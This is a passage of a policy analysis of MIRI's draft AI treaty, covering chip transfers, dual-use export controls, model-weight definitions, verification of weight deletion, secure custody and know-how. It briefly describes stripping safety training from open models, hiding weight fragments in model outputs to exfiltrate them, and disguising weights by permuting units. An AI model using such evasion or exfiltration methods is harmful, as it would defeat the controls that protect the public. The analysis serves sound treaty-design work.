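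A party that wants to transfer chips must notify the technical body at least 14 days ahead and wait for its approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Sales within and between member states have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial. In an emergency, the party may move the chips first and report as soon as it can.

Unlike the register, the rules on transfers and destruction apply to "AI chips" with no minimum size, and the draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs by name. A student selling a used gaming card would therefore have to give two weeks' notice and get an international body's approval, and a family would need a destruction certificate to throw out a broken games console. The commentary more sensibly expects parties to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. Adding that minimum to both rules would exempt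 the student and the family, but it would have to apply to the whole transaction, not each chip. Otherwise a dealer could sell one buyer a thousand RTX 4090s, more than 300 H100-equivalents in total, without giving notice.

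## Dual-use tools and equipment

The factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones, and an AI data centre needs the same kinds of transformers and chillers as a hospital. If an agreement ignored this equipment, a state could use it to produce chips that inspectors never counted. But if the agreement restricted all of it, much of the electronics industry would need permission to trade.

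Dual-use items have ordinary civilian uses but also serve the restricted activity. Export-control officials can sort them using four main tests: whether the manufacturer designed the item for the restricted activity, whether buyers mainly use it for that activity, whether it can technically serve that activity, and whether the seller knows it is going to a restricted user.

### The nuclear and Wassenaar lists

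The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include the United States, Russia and China, keeps two lists based on different tests. Its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* contain one of them, the "trigger list". Selling anything on it to a state without nuclear weapons triggers a demand for international inspections. The list includes reactors and, in the wording that the European Union's *Regulation 267/2012* (2012) reproduces, "specially designed or prepared equipment and components". This design test works well for items such as reactor pressure vessels, which have hardly any other use.

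After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had equipped a secret weapons programme partly with general industrial goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then divided its guidelines in two and added a second list of about 65 dual-use items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* govern these goods and mostly identify them by what they can do.

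Frequency changers, which supply motors with current at a chosen frequency, appear on both lists. Those built for uranium centrifuges are on the trigger list. General-purpose ones are on the second list if they meet certain numerical conditions, including an output of at least 600 hertz. A factory might want one of these for high-speed drills, so the export rules are less strict. The exporter needs a licence, but the sale doesn't trigger inspections. Members also control unlisted goods when the exporter knows they are meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

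Main use is a less stable basis for listing equipment because it changes with the market. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, NVIDIA earned more from gaming than from data centres. The next year it earned more from data centres, although many of the chips had the same basic design.

The Wassenaar Arrangement applies similar controls to conventional arms and related dual-use goods. According to the WTO, its 42 members agree on the lists by consensus and apply them through national law, but their commitment is only political. Its members include Russia but not China. Its founding text divides the dual-use goods into a basic list and annexes of more sensitive items. An older US government page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, explains that exporters could still ship some sensitive items abroad under licence exceptions, but that the government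 had promised to share as much information as possible about shipments to non-members.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* also include a document on how members select items, which has them consider whether non-members already sell the item and whether they can write a clear and objective specification for it. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, argues that all such controls rest on the assumption that governments know whom to control, can control transfers and can define the items. An AI agreement between the United States and China would put the first part of this assumption in doubt, because each government would regard the other's whole chip industry as a possible restricted user, so the agreement would have to rely mostly on technical specifications.

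### What governments have defined so far

Chip-making equipment shows that governments can write such specifications. A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the previous generation uses 193 nanometres. Nobody builds a lithography machine only for AI chips, so governments define the machines by performance. The Wassenaar list sets a limit of 45 nanometres on a calculated smallest feature:

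smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and K is a constant representing the difficulty of the process. The best 193-nanometre machines from the Dutch company ASML have an aperture of 1.35. With the Wassenaar value for K, 0.35, the result is 50 nanometres, which is outside the controls. In October 2023 the US government changed K to 0.25 in its own rules, which lowered the result for the same machines to 36 nanometres and brought them within the definition. Whoever sets the constants in a technical annex can therefore decide what a treaty covers.

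The US and Dutch governments also separated newer models from older ones by how accurately a machine aligns one layer of a chip with the next. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the newer models in September 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its controls in July 2023 without naming China as the target.

China has used similar specifications. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced case-by-case review of exports of rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or to make the equipment that produces them. It suspended the measure a month later. The US definition of an advanced logic chip starts at 16 or 14 nanometres. The two governments chose almost the same threshold even though they were writing rules against each other, so they could probably agree on wording for this part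 of a treaty.

However, a machine's specification does not fully determine what a factory can make with it. By 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre phone processors for Huawei by exposing each layer several times with older machines instead of using EUV. The US rules therefore also use the known-user test. An exporter needs a licence even for unlisted American equipment if it knows the equipment is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

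### The tests along the AI supply chain

High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked to deliver data quickly. Advanced packaging joins these stacks to a processor. The further an item is from the chip, the harder it is to tell from the item's properties whether it is used for AI.

| Item | Other uses | Most workable test |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Phone and computer processors | Technical ability: wavelength |
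| High-bandwidth memory | Scientific computers, some network equipment | Technical ability: data rate per unit of area |
| Advanced packaging lines | Other high-end processors | Technical ability, plus known customers |
| Fast network equipment | Supercomputers, ordinary cloud services | Known user or site |
| Power and cooling | Hospitals, factories, any data centre | Known site |

Concentrated supply makes the first three easier to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML makes EUV machines and that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory. TSMC dominates the packaging for frontier AI chips, and no alternative has comparable scale or yield. Since December 2024, US rules have controlled high-bandwidth memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every type in production at the time exceeded that limit.

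Nobody could write a comparable specification for a transformer or a water pump. MIRI's draft nevertheless includes networking, power supplies and cooling in its definition of "AI hardware". The draft's trade rules don't use this term, so a company may sell pumps freely. The term appears mainly in the severe measures. A party must power off AI hardware if inspectors can't establish that it is not doing forbidden work. A violator may have to give up its AI hardware, and military action against the hardware is the last resort. A broad definition makes some sense in these measures, because cutting the power or cooling stops a data centre without anyone touching the chips.

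### MIRI's graded trade rules

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts trade according to the item and the buyer.

| Item | Sale within or between parties | Sale to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved, and tracked | Presumed denied |
| AI chip manufacturing equipment | Requires consensus of the Executive Council | Presumed denied |
| Other chips at 28 nanometres or finer, and equipment to make them | Unrestricted | Requires authorisation, with no presumption either way |
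| Chips from older processes | No trade rule | No trade rule |

The consensus requirement lets the United States and China veto equipment sales to each other's factories. It covers sales within a party as well as between parties, so an American company would need China's agreement to sell an etching machine to an Intel plant in Oregon. The council has to judge how likely the receiving party is to divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

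Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. They particularly worry about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. A standard silicon wafer fits about 60 processors the size of an H100. If half of them work, a small production line of 1,000 wafers a month makes 30,000 processors a month. Mistakenly approving the equipment for this line could therefore add that many chips every month, rather than the one-time addition from a mistakenly approved chip shipment.

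A withdrawing state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment. That duty depends on the cooperation of a government that has already decided to leave. The consensus rule applies earlier, when the other parties can still refuse the sale. The council may also cap annual AI chip production to stop parties from building more capacity than they need for replacements and modest growth.

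The graded rules depend on a distinction between AI and non-AI equipment that the draft doesn't explain. It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and leaves a fuller list to an annex. It is unclear how this definition applies to a new lithography machine, which hasn't made anything yet. If "used" refers to the individual machine, a buyer could order it for phone processors, avoid the consensus rule and switch to AI chips later. If it refers to the type of machine, almost every tool in an advanced factory needs consensus, and the separate category for non-AI equipment covers little.

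The draft has a similar gap for high-bandwidth memory. It defines AI chips as those that perform "AI computations", but memory only stores data. Memory is therefore probably a non-AI advanced chip, which parties may sell to each other freely. A state could legally stockpile memory for its future AI chips, although inspectors, who monitor memory production, would know about it.

### A weather supercomputer

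In 2022, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using a supercomputer in Bologna with about 15,000 ordinary server processors. It mainly solves equations about the atmosphere and was not designed for AI. Under the Total Processing Performance formula that the draft uses for AI chips, its processors add up to about 140 H100-equivalents, far above the 16-chip threshold. At half its peak 32-bit speed, it would perform 10^24 operations in about eleven months.

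The draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters. It defines these clusters by combined computing capacity, and the commentary requires monitoring for any chips above the capacity threshold that an operator could configure to train or run AI. A supercomputer meets this test because it is technically capable of that work. Its owner might still object that its processors are not AI chips, because the draft defines AI chips mainly by design. Scher and Thiergart would probably exclude such a machine, because they expect inspectors to set aside data centres without designated AI chips.

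Under MIRI's draft, the forecasters could keep working under monitoring. Inspectors may use lighter methods at sites that are unlikely to run AI, and they may restrict the precision of calculations to separate AI work from other work. Traditional forecasting needs 32- or 64-bit numbers, while most AI training uses 16 bits or fewer. But the centre also runs a neural-network forecasting model, so a ban on low-precision arithmetic could interfere with legitimate forecasts.

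### A factory for phone and AI chips

Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which has also been used for phone processors. The draft covers any factory "producing or potentially producing" AI chips. Coverage therefore depends on what a factory is able to make, so monitoring would extend to one that currently makes only phone processors. If a factory can't be adequately monitored, it has to stop making AI chips but may continue making phone chips.

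Scher and colleagues expect little disruption because inspectors can tell the finished products apart, for example by the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Phone processors lack that memory, but most contain a neural processing unit, which the draft lists as an AI chip. Read literally, the draft would therefore require tracking phone processors. The annex would have to exclude them, perhaps by setting a minimum speed, and would also have to define "AI chip factory".

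Scher and colleagues consider a ban on making any new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible. The ban would remove the risk that someone diverts approved chips, but inspectors would still have to visit phone-chip factories to check that they were not making AI chips.

### A warehouse of gaming cards

Suppose a wholesaler has 10,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, with the combined speed of about 3,300 H100s. A definition based on design or main use would exclude them, but one based on technical capability would easily cover them. US export rules combine these criteria by exempting a chip if it is not designed or marketed for data centres and its Total Processing Performance is below 4,800. Marketing is easier to prove than design intent because officials can check the sales materials. The RTX 4090 exceeded the performance limit, so NVIDIA made a slightly slower version for China.

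The US exemption applies to each card separately, so a buyer could collect thousands of slower cards. MIRI's draft counts the cards together, so a wholesaler with that many would have to keep them at a declared site. Excluding gaming cards from the annex altogether would create an obvious source of hidden computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis and do not settle whether such chips could enable a violation.

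A rule for retailers could use the known-user test. A shop that sells single cards to many customers disperses the computing power, whereas a customer who orders 500 cards is assembling a cluster. To apply the test, the shop would have to record who its customers are, and a buyer could still evade it by using several names.

### Training software and coding agents

PyTorch is a free software library that calculates how to adjust a neural network's weights. Students use it for coursework, and AI companies use it to train very large models. It could be used for forbidden training, but so could much other scientific software, and millions of copies already exist.

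MIRI's draft forbids parties to support prohibited research by "providing controlled tools or chips". It promises an annex for its definition of AI chips, but it neither defines controlled tools nor promises an annex for them. The nuclear suppliers' dual-use list offers a precedent for narrowing the term. The suppliers amended the list "to more clearly define the standard of implementation" and included a general software note, in a notice circulated by the IAEA. Their rule excludes software that anyone can buy in a shop or that is in the public domain.

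A similar rule would exempt published software such as PyTorch. It could still cover unpublished software that a company wrote to split one training run among many hidden sites, since its purpose is evident from its design. The exemption would give a developer a reason to publish such a program, so the treaty would need a separate ban on releasing it.

An AI coding agent is a model connected to software that lets it write, run and correct programs. The same agent can repair a shop's website and test a new training method. The two tasks differ only in what the user asks the agent to do, so its design and main use don't distinguish them. A capability test would ban the agent for both tasks.

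The draft generally lets people run existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. A treaty negotiated now would need a new assessment. If an AI agent could do much of the work of AI research, the technical body might classify it as a controlled tool, but ordinary programmers would then lose access to it too.

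Providers could instead screen the requests, as many AI companies already do to detect attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and Thiergart also suggest training models to refuse to violate international agreements, and in 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time with a few years of work. Both methods are much weaker when someone runs a downloaded agent on a small private cluster, where no provider sees the requests and the user can retrain the model not to refuse.

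### How much of modern computing this covers

Critics could fairly object that these definitions cover most of modern computing. The 28-nanometre threshold includes phone processors and many of the chips in routers and cars. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two control exports of chip-making equipment, and only one, MIRI's, controls exports of non-AI chips.

An agreement can cover dual-use goods while placing only light obligations on some of them. For example, a company in one member state could sell router chips to a buyer in another without any approval, and nobody would inspect the buyer. The Wassenaar Arrangement's basic and sensitive lists show that governments can apply different duties to different grades of goods.

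The reply is weaker for countries outside the agreement. They would need international approval to import any chip at 28 nanometres or finer, and the draft does not specify whether this includes a chip inside a finished car. Scher and colleagues intend to reward countries for joining with access to AI chips and factories, but a country that stayed out could also lose access to much ordinary electronics. An annex could limit this loss by exempting finished consumer goods and restricting exports only of chips at about 14 nanometres or finer.

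Grading also requires a clear boundary wherever the duty changes sharply. In MIRI's draft, the sharpest change is between unrestricted trade in non-AI equipment and a mutual veto over AI equipment, but the same machine can belong to either category. The parties could remove that ambiguity by grading equipment only by measured performance, as the Dutch and American rules mostly do. Phone-chip makers would then need American and Chinese consent to buy their most advanced machines, which is a considerable burden, but a rule based on buyers' stated plans would be easy to evade.

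Even a well-chosen performance threshold might not stay effective. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on chip factories to weaken if dangerous training comes to need less computing power, because smaller and less advanced factories, which are easier to hide, would then be enough. In that case, the parties would have to extend the strict rules to older equipment, which many more industries use.

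## Model weights

A frontier developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce one file of weights, which anyone with access can copy for almost nothing. A model's architecture and supporting code are easier to replace because developers often publish them or rivals can work them out, whereas producing new frontier weights takes thousands of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule, controlled weights partly for this reason.

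The US rule defined a model's parameters as any values learned in training. MIRI's draft has no equivalent. Its Article II defines twenty terms but not "model" or "weights", since the draft's main duties apply to training runs and chips. Some of those duties still require an official to know which model a file contains. For example, the draft's lower limit on further training applies to any AI created before the agreement, so the official must be able to recognise an old model in a new file.

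### When two files are the same model

Exact copies are easy to recognise. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files that share one. Two governments could therefore confirm that they hold the same model without showing each other the weights.

But changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, so this test is useless against anyone who wants to hide a copy. They don't even have to change what the model does. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₁ and applies a function f to each resulting number separately, and the next layer multiplies by W₂. Someone can shuffle the rows of W₁ (the permutation P) and shuffle the columns of W₂ to match:

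(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

Reordering the units in a model's layers, along with their connections, makes the weight file look completely different but leaves the model's answers unchanged. A layer with 10,000 units has 10,000 × 9,999 × … × 1 possible orders, far too many for an inspector to try.

Compression changes the values of the weights. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, for example, reduces the number of values each weight can take from 65,536 to 16 and shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. The model's answers usually get slightly worse, but the compressed file is still the same model for nearly any purpose an agreement might have.

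Fine-tuning typically changes each weight only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) uses this to test statistically whether two models were trained independently or share an ancestor. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models, and one version still works after someone has shuffled the units. However, the tester needs both sets of weights, and the result can be disputed. Between two governments, such a dispute would involve an accusation of breaking a treaty. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model was too similar to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B to be independent work, which Huawei's research lab denied.

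Developers often distribute a fine-tuned version of a model as a small file of changes, called an adapter, instead of as a complete model. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common type of adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original 16.8 million. The adapter does nothing without the original model, but it may contain everything that makes the modified version dangerous. An agreement that covered only complete models would not cover adapters.

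A model merged from two others has weights that resemble those of both. A distilled model may share no weights with the model it learned from, so an inspector could not detect the link by comparing weight files and would have to compare the models' answers or find the training data. Some models inherit weights from one model and learn from the outputs of another. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model, so its weights come from an American model and much of its reasoning ability comes from a Chinese one.

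| Relation to the original | Best evidence | US rule of January 2025 | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Matching hash | Controlled like the original | Use allowed |
| Compressed copy | Similar weights after rounding | Controlled; named expressly for foreign-made weights | Use allowed; simple rounding is not training |
| Fine-tuned version | Statistical similarity | Adds the new training to the old total | Post-training, up to 10^23 FLOP |
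| Merger | Similarity to both parents | No express rule | Probably not a training run |
| Distilled model | Training records, similar answers | May count the teacher's training | A new model, up to 10^24 FLOP |

Which of these counts as the same model should depend on the duty. A rule about guarding weights has to include compressed and shuffled copies, because a thief could use either. A limit on further training has to cover every model descended from the original, however many small changes have been made. Ancestry hardly matters for a rule about dangerous capabilities, since a distilled model that can do the same harm needs the same treatment.

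### Export classification 4E091

The US rule is the government's only attempt so far to define model weights as a controlled item. It created entry 4E091 on the export control list, covering models trained with 10^26 or more operations, a hundred times MIRI's threshold for a ban. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. Companies based in the United States and eighteen allied countries and territories could use an exception if they met security conditions, while other applicants faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US controls. Foreign customers could still use the models through a chatbot or a programming interface, because the rule restricted only possession of the weights.

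The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that models below its 10^26 threshold had "shown concerning capabilities", but it expected controls on them to be ineffective because their weights were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. The bureau also explained that a single leak of an advanced model's weights mattered so much because a terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's abilities permanently, and further copies would be hard to stop.

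The counting rules were drafted more carefully than MIRI's in some respects. Developers had to count the operations that training requires "regardless of the implementation", which seems to exclude the repeated calculations that could push a run over MIRI's limit. The rules also covered synthetic data. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

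Suppose a company trains a secret model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then trains a small one with 10^24, mostly on the large model's answers. The large model's operations count towards the small model's total, which therefore exceeds 2 × 10^26. The small model's weights need a licence, although its own training used only a hundredth of the threshold. If the answers made up 9 per cent of the training, the total would drop to 10^24 and the weights would no longer need a licence. The company could also avoid the test by posting the answers publicly before training on them.

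The largest exclusion was for published weights. Under a general principle of US export law, these controls do not apply to information that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. The rule therefore excluded any model whose weights anyone could download. At the time, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now".

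Versions of a published model were also exempt unless someone added a large amount of training. The explanatory part of the rule set the limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The control entry in the same document gave the first figure as 2.5 × 10^25, which shows how easily a definition of derivatives can go wrong. Even the lower figure is 200 times what MIRI's draft allows for further training of an old model.

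Another exclusion raised the threshold as open models improved. The rule did not control a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the most capable published model using the best published methods. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer were not controlled. This makes sense for export controls, because there is little reason to steal a model that is worse than a freely available one. An agreement meant to limit the capability itself could not use the same rule, because it would cover fewer models each time a more capable open model was released.

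A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could therefore lawfully publish them for everyone. Few companies would publish their most valuable product, but a government that wanted to keep a capability available could ask them to.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to disregard it. The department objected to the burden on companies and the treatment of friendly countries as second-tier customers, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether the definition of weights would have worked. The same day, the department issued guidance on Chinese chips and the use of American chips for Chinese models. The rules it adopted in January and November 2026 control chips and rented computing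 power but leave weights without a comparable control.

### Models that already exist at signature

MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models because many of the 50 to 100 models above its main limit in mid-2025 were already public. Scher and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI distributes it in a compressed format that runs on a single H100. A ban on possessing models above 10^24 FLOP, like the one in Miotti's treaty, would criminalize an unknown number of people, and inspectors would have no realistic way to find them.

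The limit on further training should stop that training from making public models much more capable, but it won't stop people from removing the models' safety training. Further training must be reported only if it uses at least 10^22 FLOP, which costs roughly $10,000 at the prices MIRI assumes. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, as they describe in *BadLlama*. Under the draft, a person with downloaded weights could do the same without telling anyone.

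The case for leaving existing models in use also rested on MIRI's judgement in August 2025 that running them would not do much to advance AI research. If they did advance it, the resulting better algorithms could make up for the limits on hardware. Evidence from 2026 makes MIRI's judgement much harder to defend, at least for the best closed models.

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If the remaining three quarters still depends on people, or if everyone is waiting for chips, the laboratory may not progress much faster than before. But the direction and size of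 the change are hard to dismiss, and a treaty drafter could no longer assume that the 2025 judgement still held.

Other results from 2026 are less dramatic. In September, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Outside the AI companies, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Existing models seem to be good at carrying out AI research but considerably worse at judging its quality.

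All of these systems are closed, but the case for leaving existing models alone is strongest for public ones, so it matters how soon public weights reach the same level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open models in its comparison. Benchmarks may overstate what open models can do, because developers can tune for them, and a gap in points can't be converted directly into months. Still, it would be imprudent to assume that public models will stay useless for AI research throughout a negotiation that could take years.

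A public model capable of AI research would also weaken the ban on research itself. Scher and colleagues expect that ban to be enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a downloaded model also had those skills, the number of possible researchers would depend on the supply of chips.

An agreement signed now should therefore probably treat closed and public models differently. Only a few companies hold the most capable closed weights, so an annex could name those models and require their owners to guard them and accept monitoring of their use. For public models, the parties can realistically control only further training and large-scale use. Because these controls are lighter, a government would have a reason to publish a closed model just before the agreement takes effect. The parties could prevent this by setting a cut-off date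 before negotiations begin and forbidding publication after that date. This rule would not undo a release, but it would make the government that allowed it responsible.

### Handing over a file

A disarmament agreement might require parties to give up their most capable models. The owner of a model can hand over the file and keep a copy, whereas a party that hands over or dismantles a warhead loses an object it can't easily replace.

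The figures below show how small a model with a trillion weights is. They are simple arithmetic and do not come from any treaty draft. They assume an H100 has 80 GB of memory and exclude the working data that a running model also needs.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time to copy at 10 gigabits per second | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 25 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 13 |
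| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 7 |

The largest of these files fits on an inexpensive portable drive, and the smallest fits on some phones. MIRI's draft requires monitoring for clusters with more memory than 16 H100s. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions fit in the memory of an unmonitored cluster, but the 16-bit version is too large. Developers have already released a model of this kind in compressed form. In November 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights, in a mostly 4-bit format of about 600 GB.

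*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to prove that a single device has deleted its data, designed for small machines such as sensors. An inspector who knows that the device has exactly n bits of memory sends it n random bits. The device can store them all only by overwriting everything else. It must then send the random bits back, or send a short code that it can calculate only from the complete set.

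Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps k bits of the old file has room for only n − k of the n new bits and has to guess the other k. Its chance of guessing correctly is 2⁻ᵏ. If it keeps 100 bits, only a few words of text, the chance is about one in 10³⁰.

The same idea could work on data-centre equipment. At 10 gigabits per second, filling the 80 GB of memory on one H100 takes 64 seconds, and filling a server with 30 TB of solid-state storage would take nearly seven hours. Inspectors would have to include every drive and memory chip in the machine. For the proof to hold, they also have to know how much memory the device really has, since a hidden drive could hold the old file during the test. And they have to cut the device off from others, or it could send its random bits elsewhere and retrieve them when asked.

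If the conditions hold, inspectors know that this server no longer contains the model, but not whether copies remain on other servers or drives. The accounting used for chips doesn't help, because it assumes that stock grows only through deliveries, and weights can be copied. To prove that no copy remains, inspectors would have to examine every storage device on which anyone could have put one, including devices in countries outside the agreement.

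A developer can quickly lose track of copies of its model's weights, as Meta did with its first Llama model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate, and no inspection could have limited access to approved researchers again.

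Deletion may still be worth requiring. It removes the copy that the owner uses every day, and an official who secretly keeps another has to involve other people, any of whom could report it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, and these are among the few ways to learn about a hidden file. But a government shouldn't give up something it can't rebuild in exchange for a rival deleting its weights, because the rival may have kept a copy.

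### Custody, sealed storage, access and chips

Several weaker measures can replace surrender. They differ mainly in whether they still do anything if the owner has a secret copy.

| Measure | What it can prevent | Effect on a copy already hidden elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Custody in a guarded data centre | New copies leaving | None |
| Sealed storage | One party using the sealed copy alone | None |
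| Access for inspectors | Undeclared use at the site | None, unless someone brings it there |
| Control of chips | Large-scale use | Limits how much anyone can run it |

Custody keeps a model in use while making its weights difficult to remove. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep weights inside a highly secure, closely monitored data centre. They see this as a way to supervise all copies of a model, which is otherwise hard because every copy has to be known. The stricter security Anthropic introduced for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 included limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are large files, their transfer is easier to detect than that of something small, such as a password.

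Such limits have to let the model's answers through, and a thief could hide pieces of the model in them. If a site sent out a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, and all of that traffic were stolen data, 2 TB would take almost six days to leave and the 4-bit version a day and a half. In a 2025 preprint, Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues proposed repeating some of the model's calculations to check whether it would really have given those answers. Small differences between machines leave some room for hidden data, but on a model with 30 billion weights their method slowed theft by a factor of more than 200. With that slowdown, stealing the 2 TB file would take over three years.

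A limit on network traffic would not stop a spy from carrying model weights out on a drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and break-ins. It concluded that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies. Two governments that agreed to guard their models would be promising security that neither may be able to provide, and each would suspect the other first if its weights were stolen.

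MIRI's draft could create another target because it lets a technical body request copies of a model during a monitored training run, including the finished version. If the body kept these copies, it would gradually collect everyone's permitted models, although the draft requires it to have "robust security practices". Inspectors may not remove data from the training facility, which suggests that they should examine the copies there. The promised annex would need to settle whether the body may keep any copies.

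Sealed storage suits a model that both sides want out of use but neither wants to destroy. The owner encrypts the file with a key K, under inspection. The parties then generate a random number A of the same length and calculate B = K ⊕ A, which records, bit by bit, where K and A differ. One government keeps A and the other keeps B. Neither number alone gives any information about the key, but combining them restores it. The parties could reopen the model if both decided it was safe, which may make sealing easier to accept than deletion. They would also have to make sure nobody kept K itself.

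Inspectors with access to a data centre can check which model is running there. Scher and Thiergart describe using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that run only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could use this hardware to confirm that the model they tested has the same weights as the one serving customers, without seeing the weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Even secure hardware would confirm only what runs on it, so these checks work best when the parties already know where nearly all the large clusters are.

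Controlling chips is the only one of these measures that affects public models and secret copies, but it can't stop all use. A compressed trillion-weight model fits on seven H100s, and it can run slowly from a server's ordinary memory, which MIRI's cluster definition doesn't count. Chip controls can limit the number of tasks a model does at once, which matters most if the worry is automated research.

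The limit is still fairly generous. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the cluster could produce at most 7,900 tokens a second, enough for about 160 simultaneous agents at 50 tokens a second each. Kimi K2 Thinking uses only about 32 billion of its weights per token, which raises the maximum to nearly 5,000 agents, although memory and other bottlenecks would keep the real number far lower. MIRI based the 16-chip limit on how long a forbidden training run would take. If existing models can do useful AI research, the parties would also have to decide how many agents they are willing to let run unmonitored.

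## Algorithms and know-how

A company that deleted every copy of a model's weights could train the model again, because its staff would still know how. Some of what they know is public, such as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Some is a trade secret, such as the exact mixture of text the company trains on. The training code is in files that people can copy as easily as weights. Staff also have tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced researcher may sense which of ten promising small experiments will still work on a thousand times as many chips.

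The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put in a document or computer file and send to strangers, from tacit knowledge, which they can't pass on effectively that way. To acquire tacit knowledge, a newcomer usually has to work alongside someone who has it.

No agreement can make a party give up its algorithms or know-how. A company can hand over a secret document, but the person who wrote it remembers much of the content. A company that hands over code may have kept a copy, as with weights. An engineer who teaches her skill to someone else still has it afterwards. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research that would add to this knowledge, without requiring anyone to surrender what they already know, because better methods would let developers reach forbidden capabilities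 with permitted amounts of computation.

### Four kinds of restricted research

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues names four kinds of research and restricts research only if it "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. Article VIII of the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names five kinds and has no such general condition.

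| Subject | Scher and colleagues | Book website |
|---|---|---|
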